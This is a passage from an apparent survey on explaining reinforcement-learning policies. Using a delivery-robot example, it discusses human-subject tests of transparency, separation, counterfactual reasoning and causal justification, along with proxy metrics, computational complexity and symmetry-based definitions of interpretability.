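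An earlier experiment on single predictions suggests that people may not notice errors in a clear model either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and only some participants could see its weights. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. If the same holds for policies, someone could pass a test of transparency and still overlook a fault in one.

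### Locating a fault

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend judging explanations by what people can do with them, and debugging is one of their main examples. Debugging suits separation especially well because an engineer divides a policy into parts to find which one has failed. The nine clinicians who reviewed INTERPOLE's reconstructions said which they preferred, but this does not test whether they could find a fault.

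The Ms. Pac-Man experiment comes closer because its agents differed in their rewards, so participants who named the right goal had identified what made an agent unusual. The agent that tried to lose lives resembles one whose designers entered a reward with the wrong sign. With the reward forecast, participants recognised this agent 50.5% of the time but averaged about 30% on the other three. Towers and colleagues point out that it was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. With saliency maps, participants most often answered that this agent was trying to eat dots.

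But the participants knew that only the goal varied. An engineer with a failing robot does not know whether to suspect the sensor, the beliefs, the scores or the choice rule, and faults in different parts can cause the same symptoms. A full test of separation should include such faults.

### Predicting an altered case

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether people can predict a policy's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. Participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions about the agent when it started elsewhere. There were three kinds of video:

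- *Random*: ordinary runs from the training room.
- *Critical*: runs from the training room that included the states where the agent was most certain of its action.
- *Counterfactual*: runs in which a separate program moved the agent to a random reachable place before the agent's own policy took over.

In the first task, participants had to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos. One of the false options always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way from the agent. People who had seen counterfactual videos were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for critical videos and 4% for random ones. The difference was statistically significant, but each group had only ten people. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the counterfactual videos brought people roughly up to chance, while the critical and random videos misled them. Frost and colleagues noticed that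 many participants assumed an agent that did well in one place would do well everywhere.

In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point. The group shown counterfactual videos scored 69.0%, the critical group 64.1% and the random group 63.2%, with no significant difference. Each participant saw one of two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who answered "fail" every time would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

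*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested answers to "why not" questions with a design that other researchers could adopt for counterfactual tests. Participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed to do a task, with an explanation of which conditions were missing. They then had to predict the team's behaviour on a second map, so they had to apply the explanation to a new case and could not simply repeat it. They answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately.

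### Judging whether a choice was sound

A person who understands the justification for an action should be able to tell a good choice from a bad one, whatever the outcome. The robot that got stuck on a low battery had made the better choice but was unlucky. If it had taken the same route with a high battery after a "blocked" reading and got through, it would have made a bad choice and been lucky.

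Existing studies of causal explanations mostly measure how well people predict an agent's actions. In the 2019 experiment by Madumal and colleagues, 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II, received explanations and predicted what the agents would do. People given explanations from the action influence model predicted better than those given either of two baseline kinds of explanation. This is good evidence that a causal account of the game can help people anticipate an agent, but it does not show whether they could recognise a poor decision that happened to work.

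Zhang and colleagues tested their CausalXRL graphs with eight experts in strategy games, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. Each expert used a causal graph to answer one question about what would happen next, and used past states and feature-importance scores to answer another. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right with the states and scores. If the two kinds of help were equally good, the chance that all four experts whose results differed would do better with the graph is 1/16. The researchers treat the result as exploratory.

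One expert thought there was a contradiction between two arrows in a graph, which showed that more heavy units meant fewer ranged units and vice versa. The expert did not see that the agent was trading one kind of unit off against the other until the experimenter explained it, so the graph alone was not enough for this expert.

### Why policies are hard to test on people

People can learn a lot about a policy just by watching it. If the delivery robot's battery is high on half its deliveries, it goes short straight after the first reading about 80% of the time. Someone who always answered "go short" would therefore do well on randomly chosen deliveries without knowing that the robot has a battery. Researchers can account for this by choosing situations that call for different actions and by including a control group that watches the policy for as long as the others study the explanation.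 Asking the same person before and after an explanation, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues did, is less reliable on its own, because people may improve by thinking about the question again.

Short tests also miss errors that develop over many steps. A participant may correctly predict that the robot will read again without knowing what it will do with the result. In a separate test by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 used its own explanations to predict the rescue agent's next action. GPT-4's predictions were right 80% of the time when the agent was still some way from its current goal, but only 40% of the time when the current action would complete that goal. The tree's path covered the current decision and usually contained too little information about what came next.

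Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault appears once in 100 deliveries, four randomly chosen deliveries have only about a 4% chance of including it. Researchers therefore have to plant such faults in the test.

The choice of participants also affects the results. Frost and colleagues suggest that crowd workers have little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent, and propose testing developers instead. But experts may score well because of what they already know about the game, not because the explanation helped them. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, though, age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and the game together accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy. All the participants in that study were crowd workers, so it doesn't show how engineers would have done.

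### Measures that need no participants

Because of these difficulties, some researchers prefer measures that involve no people. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, object that user studies serve a particular audience and that their results are subjective and vary between groups. Inductive logic programming is a method that finds logical rules from examples, using a vocabulary that a person supplies. Applied to the robot's deliveries, it might produce "go short if the latest reading is clear". Veronese and colleagues extract such rules from an agent's behaviour and measure four things:

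- *activation rate*, how well the rules for an action match what the agent does;
- *feature coverage*, how much each feature contributes to the decisions;
- *syntactic distance*, how much two sets of rules differ in form;
- *semantic distance*, how much they differ in meaning.

These measures can reveal changes that do not appear in the return. For example, two stages of training may earn equal rewards with different strategies, and the distances between their rules would show the difference. The measures are also repeatable, which matters when an engineer has to compare hundreds of versions of a policy.

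Meeting the four demands doesn't show that a person understands the rules, because the demands, like inference time and policy size, don't depend on what the variables are called. It also doesn't guarantee that the rules identify the right cause, such as the lamp rather than the battery.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) use a different proxy in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, REACT, searches for starting states that lead to informative demonstrations of a policy. It scores them by how many places the agent visits, how much each run differs from the others, and how certain the agent is of its actions. One aim is to rely less on human evaluators. But the counterfactual videos in Frost and colleagues' study were also designed to be diverse, with starting points spread evenly over the reachable places, and viewers still did little better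 than chance in the first task. Diverse demonstrations may help, but researchers still need to test what viewers learn from them.

Researchers who use proxies often accept that these need to be checked with users. Kohler and colleagues, who use inference time and policy size as proxies, note that surveys call for testing beliefs about interpretability with users. Ringer and Tokic write that controlled user studies are still needed to establish whether pruning helps. To check a proxy, researchers could take policies that differ widely on it, test people on each, and see whether the proxy ranks the policies in the same order as the test results. If it does, the proxy can stand in for user tests on similar policies and tasks.

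*XRL-Bench* (2024) also objects that human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive. This is a strong argument against ratings, and the preferences in Zhang, Guo and colleagues' study support it. It is much weaker against tests with correct answers, because a persuasive but false explanation should lower people's scores. Gyevnar and Towers accordingly call a measure objective if it records what people do, and treat ratings as a complement.

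### A protocol for the delivery robot

The following protocol tests all four demands on the same 120 people, half of them engineers and half crowd workers. A computer assigns 60 to an explanation group and 60 to a control group, with 30 engineers in each. Everyone reads a description of the robot's task, including the correct scores and the sensor's accuracy, and watches 40 recorded deliveries.

The explanation group then spends 15 minutes with the robot's decision tree and a panel that displays its battery reading, belief, scores and choice rule. Participants can change each of these and see what the robot would do. The control group spends 15 minutes watching more deliveries. During the tests, the explanation group can consult the tree and panel of each new robot, and the control group can replay recordings of that robot. The tests come in random order, and each uses different robots so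 that a fault in one test does not affect the answers in another.

| Demand | Task | Planted fault | Pass mark for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Predict the action in each of the six situations the robot can reach | With a high battery, the robot goes long after "blocked" then "clear" | All six correct, in an average of 20 seconds or less |
| Separation | Name the faulty part in eight cases | Two cases each of a fault in perception, beliefs, scores and choice rule | Seven of eight |
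| Counterfactual reasoning | Answer two "what if" questions about each of three robots | A coin toss decides whether each robot's rule tests the battery or the lamp | All six correct |
| Causal justification | Say whether the robot made the best choice on each of eight deliveries | On four deliveries, a stuck lamp sends the robot short despite a high battery | Seven of eight |

In the transparency test, the recordings leave out the situation with the fault. People who rely on common sense will expect the robot to go short there, so they will get five of the six answers right. Only those who read the tree will get all six.

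The separation test uses four faults, three of which produce identical behaviour on every delivery. In the perception fault, the battery gauge is stuck at "high". In the score fault, the long route on a low battery is scored +4 instead of −9. In the choice-rule fault, the rule always looks up the high-battery score. The fourth, the belief fault, sets the starting probability that the corridor is blocked at 0.5 instead of 0.3, which makes the robot take the long route after one "blocked" reading with a high battery. A perfect observer without the panel could recognise the belief fault but would have to guess among the other three. That observer would average four correct answers and have about a 2% chance of reaching seven.

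The counterfactual questions start from a delivery on which the robot went short, with a low battery, a lit lamp and a "blocked" reading. Participants say what the robot would have done if someone had charged the battery but the lamp had stayed on, and what it would have done if the bulb had failed. In both cases, a robot that tests the battery would have acted differently from one that tests the lamp. In every recording, the lamp is lit exactly when the battery is low, so someone who only watches the recordings has a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly for all three robots.

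In all eight deliveries in the justification test, the sensor reads "blocked" once and the robot takes the short route. That choice is sound in the four deliveries with a low battery and unsound in the four with a high one. In each set of four, the robot gets through twice and gets stuck twice, so anyone who judges the choice by its outcome will score four out of eight.

The policy meets a demand if at least 80% of the explanation group pass the test and their pass rate is at least 30 percentage points above the control group's. With pass rates of 80% and 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 points. The researchers should set these thresholds before the study begins and report the engineers' and crowd workers' results separately.

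At the end, participants rate how much they trust each robot. The ratings do not count towards any pass mark, but the researchers can use them to check whether people have less trust in the robots that test the lamp than in those that test the battery.

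## Where the four demands conflict

In the protocol, the explanation group works with both a decision tree and a panel. The group could not detect a wrong score or a wrong belief from the tree alone, but the panel takes longer to read. Meeting one demand can therefore make another harder to meet. Two demands might conflict because no policy could logically meet both, because they compete for limited size or effort, or because they serve different purposes, so that two correct answers seem to contradict each other.

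The delivery robot, with its tree and panel, can meet all four demands, so no two of them are logically incompatible. Every conflict between them therefore comes from competition for size or effort, or from a difference in purpose.

### Transparency and separation: ten readings

The robot's six-line rule works on raw readings and needs no probability theory, but it is short because the robot never takes more than two readings. If the robot had to take ten readings before choosing a route, each either "blocked" or "clear", there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories, and a flat rule would have to cover all of them for each battery level. A decision tree can stop testing once the remaining readings cannot change the answer, but with a high battery it would still need 462 leaves. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that policies based on history can grow exponentially with the number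 of steps, a problem *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) calls the curse of history.

A separated policy needs only two lines. With a high battery, the robot takes the long route if its belief that the corridor is blocked is above 0.3, and with a low battery if the belief is above 0.95. This loses nothing, but somebody has to calculate the belief. If k of the ten readings are "blocked", the odds that the corridor is blocked are

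(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 4.5ᵏ ÷ 8¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

Each "blocked" reading multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each "clear" reading divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Six "blocked" readings give odds of 0.87 to 1, which is a belief of 0.46. Few people could work this out while watching the robot. They can have a short rule or inputs that they can check by eye, but not both.

This trade-off arises when size is limited, and a better description sometimes removes it. Here it is enough to count the "blocked" readings. The robot should take the long route after six or more with a high battery, and after seven or more with a low battery. This rule gives the same actions as the one based on belief, and anyone can follow it. It works only because the order of the readings doesn't matter. If the corridor switched between blocked and clear with probability 0.2 between readings, "blocked" followed by "clear" would give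 a belief of 0.16, and the reverse order would give 0.57. With a high battery, the robot would have to act differently in the two cases, although the count is the same.

Beliefs can also become too large to read. If ten corridors could each be blocked, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and the belief would generally consist of 1,023 separate probabilities.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that keep a few memory states instead of the full history or a belief. Each memory state has a table of actions and a table for switching to another memory state. Azeem and colleagues rewrite both tables as decision trees without changing the policy. In one example, a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid without running out of fuel. The policy's tables had 50 rows for actions and 555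 for switching, and the switching trees were more than 12 times smaller than the switching tables.

The team could then state the complete rules in a few English sentences, but this did not give them an intuitive grasp of the behaviour. They had to work out that moving south, then east, north and west meant "we are going in circles". The memory states are labelled only with numbers, so a reader who can follow every rule still has to discover what each state records.

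### A readable tree over unreadable concepts

A camera makes the trade-off between transparency and separation harder to avoid, because nobody has a short readable rule that works on raw pixels. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, built a policy that chooses skills for a robot arm in tasks such as heating bread and brewing coffee. It works in stages:

1. A language model proposes a list of relevant concepts, such as whether an object is inside a container.
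2. A vision-language model labels each training image with a yes or no for every concept.
3. A fixed neural network turns each image into features, and a trained layer converts these into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept.
4. A decision tree compares the numbers with thresholds and selects a skill.

Anyone can follow the tree, but it can't explain why the value for "object inside container" might be 0.4 when the object is plainly inside. The opaque step is now the calculation of the concept rather than the choice of skill. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) notes that concept extractors in general are usually deep networks and so are not interpretable. It proposes, as one remedy, restricting each extractor to a limited part of the input. Wen and colleagues also train the concept values to predict the correct skill, which can encourage leakage.

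Moving the opacity is still useful because, when the arm selects the wrong skill, an engineer can see whether a concept value was wrong or the tree responded badly to a correct one. Wen and colleagues corrected individual decisions by changing a concept value, without retraining, but the network may make the same mistake on the next similar image. An engineer who measured only the size of the tree would overestimate how transparent the policy is.

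### Transparency and causal justification: rules without reasons

The robot's tree has a rule that when the battery is low, the robot should enter a corridor reported as blocked. The tree contains no reason for this rule. To explain it, an engineer has to add a model of the world and a set of preferences. For the robot, these consist of eight numbers: the 0.3 chance of a blocked corridor, two sensor probabilities, four route scores and the penalty for a second reading. The reader also needs Bayes' rule and the calculation that looks one step ahead. The full explanation is much longer than the tree's three tests.

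The reason for a single action can be short. For example, a "blocked" reading is wrong about a third of the time, and with a low battery the long route scores almost as badly as getting stuck. Most listeners could follow this reason, but it explains the action in only one of the six situations.

Comparing actions can involve more numbers when the task is longer. Ruggeri and colleagues' *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* trains additional functions to predict the expected outcomes of an action at each future step, so that people can compare the actions the policy would choose with those it would reject. With three kinds of outcome over 40 steps, comparing two actions for a single decision involves 240 numbers.

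Zhang's targeting policy also gives a rule without the reason for it. Under the best three-clause sentence, customers receive a promotion if they spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, or if they spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. The sentence is the entire policy, so readers can see exactly who qualifies, but it doesn't explain why spending in spring should count against someone. That condition is included because the rule as a whole had the highest estimated profit.

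This conflict also comes from size, and an engineer can reduce it by showing the tree first and the reasons on request. Someone then has to keep the two consistent, because if an engineer corrects a score without recalculating the tree, the reasons will describe a policy that the robot does not follow.

### Counterfactuals and justification: hindsight and foresight

Hindsight and foresight give different but correct answers about which route was better on the delivery where the robot got stuck with a low battery. In hindsight, the long route was better by one point, but when the robot had to choose, the short route's expected score was 5.83 points higher.

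Interventions and counterfactuals differ in what they take as known. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) makes this explicit by using one type of query for both and changing only the observation it takes as given. The framework deals with model predictions, but the same idea applies to the robot's scores.

| What the comparison takes as known | Probability that the corridor is blocked | Short route | Long route | Advantage of the short route |
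|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the low battery | 0.30 | 4 | −9 | 13 |
| The "blocked" reading as well | 0.66 | −3.17 | −9 | 5.83 |
| The outcome as well | 1 | −10 | −9 | −1 |

The verdicts serve different purposes. An accident review is meant to find what would have prevented or reduced a particular loss, so it needs hindsight. In hindsight, the stuck robot's route hardly mattered. A high battery would have raised the expected score for that delivery from −10 to 2.1, so the review should probably recommend charging the robot before it leaves.

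An engineer needs foresight to judge the policy. After a "blocked" reading with a low battery, the long route would be slightly better on the deliveries where the robot gets stuck but much worse on the others. A review board that examined only accidents would see only cases that favour the long route, and might impose a rule that makes the robot perform worse.

Judging the robot by what it could foresee can also excuse a bad choice if the judgment relies on the robot's own numbers. Suppose someone moves the robot to a building where the corridor is blocked 90% of the time but leaves its starting probability at 0.3. After a "blocked" reading with a low battery, the robot would still calculate a value of −3.17 for the short route. The correct value is −9.52, so the long route would be better. The robot's justification would accurately describe why it chose the short route, but the choice would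 still be wrong. A reviewer has to check the robot's beliefs against what happens in the building before accepting its justification.

### Separation with counterfactuals and justification

Separation and counterfactual reasoning also differ in purpose. Separation helps an engineer find a faulty part by holding everything else fixed. To test only the choice between routes, the engineer can set the battery to high, keep the belief at 0.66 and rule out a second reading. The robot then takes the long route, for a score of 4. But to work out what would have happened on the stuck delivery with a high battery, the engineer has to let later events change as well, including the second reading that the robot would have taken.

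Separation conflicts least with causal justification. An engineer builds a justification from the belief and the scores, which are easier to find in a policy that keeps the two separate.

### Correct local answers and an unknown rule

Elashkin and Grumberg motivate their work with the example of a taxi agent that usually drives well but suddenly turns into a wall. Someone investigating the turn needs an answer about one state rather than a summary of the policy. Problems arise when people treat a collection of such answers as knowledge of the whole policy.

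Suppose a person knows nothing about the ten-reading rule for a high battery, asks what the robot would do after 1,000 of the 1,024 possible histories, and gets a correct answer each time. The robot could still take either route after each of the remaining 24, which leaves 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible rules. If the person knows that the robot counts "blocked" readings and compares the count with a threshold, only 12 rules are possible, and four well-chosen questions identify the right one.

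Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general version of this. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the explained output alone would allow. An ordinary counterfactual gives one input with a different output. It is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because for any pattern of outputs on the sample, some tree produces that pattern and agrees with the counterfactual. The same is true of any finite number of such counterfactuals. They become informative if the recipient also knows that the tree's depth is limited.

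A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer input must then give the original output. Elashkin and Grumberg's minimal counterfactual states have this guarantee. Günther and colleagues note that practical methods usually lack it because they rely on approximate searches. They similarly find that, for trees of unlimited depth, a rule of the form "in cases like this, the output is the same" is informative if it always holds, but not if it only usually holds.

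These theorems concern tables of continuously varying inputs. A policy with eight states doesn't have this problem, because a person can learn all of it by asking eight questions. Seeking local answers therefore takes effort away from understanding the whole policy, and how much work it takes to get from local answers to that understanding depends on how many situations there are and what the person already knows about the rule.

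Research has concentrated on local explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that nearly all existing counterfactual methods belong to one local type and that the trade-offs with global explanations are poorly understood. Veronese and colleagues write that explanations of whole policies often come from limited sets of trajectories, with no formal check on how well the explanations apply to new situations.

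### How hard explanations are to compute

Some of the effort is computational. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing classes of model by how hard it is to answer particular questions about them. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs. Both papers studied models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, which would include a policy that chooses between two routes.

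| Question | Decision tree | Linear rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter this action? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Are these facts enough to determine this action? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that determines this action? | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest set of variables that determines every action? | Efficient | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

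"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known efficient method, and most experts believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

The top row is the basic counterfactual question. For a tree, a program can check each leaf with a different action and count the tests on its path whose results would have to change. For a linear rule, the program ranks the inputs by how much each supports the current output and changes the most important ones first, but there is no comparable shortcut for a neural network.

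The third question is hard for trees because there may be a vast number of sets to compare. For example, when the battery is high and all ten readings are "blocked", any six readings are enough to determine the long route, so there are 210 equally small reasons. Bassan and colleagues prove that the question about every action has only one minimal set of variables, in this case all ten readings, which makes that question easier for trees. But the answer only lists the variables that matter and doesn't explain how the robot uses them.

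Neither trees nor linear rules are best for every question about a policy's actions. In their INTERPRETER paper, Kohler and colleagues cite Barceló and colleagues as showing that such questions can be answered efficiently for decision trees but not for neural networks. This is true of finding the smallest change to the input that would change the action, but finding the smallest set of facts that is enough to determine the action is hard even for a tree.

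Other readable models can be harder to explain than trees. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) found that some explanations take more computation for a set of if-then rules than for a decision tree. Many of their proofs involve checking whether a model gives the same output for every input. Someone can check this in a tree by looking at the leaves, but with a set of rules they have to find out whether the rules together cover every case.

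Combining readable models creates a similar problem. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that for a random forest, in which many trees vote, it is hard to find even a reason from which no fact can be removed. This is easy for a single tree, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). But it becomes hard for a single tree too if the reason only has to hold with a certain probability. Allowing exceptions can therefore make the reason harder to find and, by Günther and colleagues' result, less informative. The global version may again be easier than the local one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) reports that, under certain assumptions about the data, a simple step-by-step method comes within a constant factor of the best global explanation, while the local problem allows no such approximation.

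All these results describe the worst case as models grow, whereas any computer could immediately answer every question about the delivery robot. Barceló and colleagues also stress that they measure computation and do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

### Performance as a fifth pressure

An engineer who has satisfied the four demands may still reject the policy because it performs badly. Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending, may need more than 130 inputs, yet it does not appear to be more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables. They also argue that people find and fix errors more easily in models they understand, which improves accuracy. When many models perform almost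 equally well, it is more likely that at least one is interpretable.

Mansour and colleagues' proof for mazes uses the same kind of freedom. A maze often has several shortest routes, so they could choose, from the best policies, one that is easy to write as a tree. They say nobody knows how much performance, if any, an interpretable policy must give up in games such as Go and chess, because a good interpretable policy might exist that no one has found.

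Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. For example, if half the robot's deliveries start with a high battery, the best rule with no tests is always to go short, which averages 4.00. The best tree with one test averages 4.28, with two 5.47 and with three 5.51. Compared with allowing three tests, a limit of two lowers the average by only 0.04, but a limit of one lowers it by 1.23.

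Experiments support both sides. With 64 nodes, Kohler and colleagues' INTERPRETER programs matched or beat neural networks on six of eight Atari games. The programs failed to control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and did not match the network in Tennis. Wen and colleagues' ConceptTree completed more tasks overall than the four methods they compared it with. Three of those methods also used concepts, and the fourth was a vision-language model that chose skills from a description of the task, so the comparison does not show how well a network trained directly on the same skills could do.

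Zhang reports that the policy written as a readable sentence earned 16% more than sending the promotion to everyone, but 23 cents less per customer each month than the black box. For a firm with ten million customers, that shortfall would come to $2.3 million a month. If the firm faced a 10% chance of a $20 million fine from a regulator, the expected fine would be $2 million. If it compared only these sums, it might keep the black box.

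### Whose demand comes first

An *engineer* with a failing robot needs separation most, because the repair depends on which part is at fault. Local explanations that prove little about the whole policy can still help. Günther and colleagues accept them as debugging heuristics, since an engineer can test a suggestion and discard it if it is wrong.

An *operator* working beside the robot needs to know what it will do next and when to intervene. Transparency therefore comes first, especially the ability to compute one action quickly. A belief of 0.66 and a table of scores would slow the operator down, but one prepared explanation of why the robot sometimes enters a corridor reported as blocked could prevent an unnecessary emergency stop. Rudin and colleagues add that an interpretable model helps people decide whether to trust it but does not necessarily create trust. An operator may reasonably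 decide not to trust the model.

An *auditor* has to establish what the robot does in every permitted situation, so statements about individual deliveries are not enough. The readable rule must be the deployed policy, or someone must prove that the two agree. Günther and colleagues' theorems apply even if the company chooses its explanations honestly. The auditor then needs the beliefs and scores to judge whether the rule is sound, using foresight for the policy and hindsight for accidents. Zhang notes that researchers disagree about whether local explanations of a black box should satisfy regulators.

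A *person affected* usually starts with a question about one case. Someone whose parcel arrived late wants to know why, and perhaps what would have made it arrive on time. Zhang describes a similar conversation in which a shop customer learns that someone else got a discount and asks how to qualify for the next one. The answer has to be short enough to say aloud, and a counterfactual about the robot's battery does not help a recipient who cannot charge it.

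Sometimes the person objects to the preferences themselves. A wheelchair user trapped behind the stuck robot may accept that it followed its rule correctly but object that −10 is too small a penalty. To raise that objection, they have to know the scores.

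## Attempts to reduce the four demands to one

An engineer, an operator, an auditor and a parcel recipient can all ask for an interpretable robot but want different things. "Interpretable" may have several meanings, or these people may each want part of a single property that nobody has defined properly. Three papers from 2026 look for a common basis, one in a set of mathematical conditions, another in a true causal model, and the third in a rule for matching claims to evidence.

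### Interpretability as four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions give engineers no formal way to test whether a model is interpretable, or to design one that is. They propose a definition based on symmetries, which are transformations that preserve some structure of the model, and hypothesise that four are enough.

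*Inference equivariance* makes precise the idea that a person can predict a model's output. It requires a translation between the model's variables and the person's. Suppose the robot's program stores a first "blocked" reading with a low battery as the codes (1, 0, 0), and stores "go short" as action 0. There are then two ways to get from the codes to an action in words:

```
   codes (1, 0, 0)      --- robot's policy --->    action 0
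          |                                            |
      translate                                    translate
          v                                            v
"blocked", low battery  --- person's rule ---->   "go short"
```

Someone can run the program and translate the action, or translate the codes and apply the person's own rule. The diagram *commutes* if both paths give the same result for every input x:

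τ(π(x)) = π_h(τ(x)),

where π is the robot's policy, π_h is the person's rule and τ is the translation. The robot has eight states, so eight comparisons are enough to check it.

Barbiero and colleagues consider this ability to predict outputs essential but not sufficient, for three reasons. First, checking every input is usually impossible. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Second, the diagram depends on the translation, which may be wrong. Third, a person may predict every output without understanding how the model works internally. The other three symmetries address these problems.

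*Information invariance* makes the check feasible. The model has to act on a summary Z of its input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In terms of mutual information,

I(Y; X | Z) = 0,

which means that the full input adds nothing about the output once someone knows the summary. The summary must also vary much less than the input. For a robot that takes ten readings, the number of "blocked" readings is such a summary. Together with the battery level, it reduces 2,048 cases to 22.

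*Concept-closure invariance* requires a translation to keep the set of objects a concept covers the same. In this framework, a concept pairs a description with the set of objects that fit it. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because the same objects fit both words. Similarly, an engineer can translate the robot's variable "blocked" as "something is in the way" only if both are true on the same occasions.

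The result of this check depends on which occasions the engineer includes. Suppose that, in the tree that tests the warning lamp, the designer labels the lamp variable "low battery". The label passes on the recorded deliveries, because the lamp was lit exactly when the battery was low. It fails once someone adds a delivery with a broken bulb, so although the condition is exact, applying it well depends on someone thinking of such cases.

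*Structural invariance* concerns how the model behaves. The model must come from a class that its user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can only add up weighted inputs cannot represent this model. A researcher who can also use a term that is nonzero only when both inputs are 1 can represent it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

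### How the symmetries relate to the four demands

| Symmetry | What it requires of the robot | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | A person's rule gives the robot's action in every state | Transparency |
| Information invariance | A camera image affects the action only through a short summary | Separation of perception from choice |
| Concept-closure invariance | "Blocked" means the same to the person as in the program | Separation, with readable variables |
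| Structural invariance | The rule is of a kind that the person can follow | Transparency |

Transparency fits this scheme best, but not completely. The framework represents a model as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each output for each input but not how the model computes it. The robot's decision tree, linear rule and small network all give the same actions, so they count as one model and should pass or fail together. Yet Barbiero and colleagues exclude models that use an unrestricted neural network to get from concepts to outputs, because such networks have no well-defined structure. This exclusion depends on how the model is written, which its conditional distribution cannot show.

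*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) offers a rival definition that compares interpretability to the length of a model's description and makes it independent of domain knowledge. By that standard, the robot's tree is equally interpretable with coded or named variables, whereas under concept closure the coded tree needs a sound translation first. So even researchers who want one definition disagree about whether the meaning of the variables matters.

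Separation is only partly covered. Information invariance and concept closure can divide perception from choice, but no symmetry divides beliefs from preferences.

Barbiero and colleagues treat counterfactual reasoning as something people can do with an interpretable model, rather than as one of the symmetries. It follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. They show that aligning concepts, intervening and answering counterfactual questions are all forms of Bayesian inversion, or reasoning from evidence back to its probable sources. For counterfactuals, this requires background variables that contain all the randomness. The symmetries do not determine those variables, so two models can satisfy all four symmetries and give the same probabilities, yet disagree about what would have happened on a particular delivery.

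Of the four demands, causal justification is the hardest to fit under a single definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), an earlier paper that defines interpretability as inference equivariance, notes that Miller's definition differs mainly in its emphasis on the cause of a decision. A summary that satisfies information invariance can discard information needed to justify a decision. For example, the robot takes the short route after a "clear" reading, and also after a "blocked" reading with a low battery. A summary that merges these cases still determines the action, but the short route is worth 8.98 in one case and −3.17 in the other, so nobody could use the summary to explain what the robot expected.

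The merged summary also shows that a framework for single predictions is incomplete for sequential decisions. The probability of getting stuck is 0.05 after "clear" and 0.66 after "blocked", so a person who has only the summary can predict the robot's action but not what happens next. To follow a whole delivery, the person needs another commuting diagram, from the present state and action to the next state. If both diagrams commute exactly and use the same translation, they can be chained for any number of steps. The framework has rules for combining processes, so this extension looks possible, but the person would have to understand the building as well as the robot, and small errors in either diagram would accumulate.

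*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, changes the list. It derives three symmetries from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity. The model's concept scores must rise when the user's do, its output must depend only on shared concepts, and it must combine those concepts in a way the user can follow. Different premises would lead to different symmetries. The paper leaves open whether three are enough, and presents only the method of deriving symmetries from premises as general.

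The later paper also turns each symmetry into a measurement. For a model with one output and one concept, the violation of the second symmetry is

1 − cos²θ,

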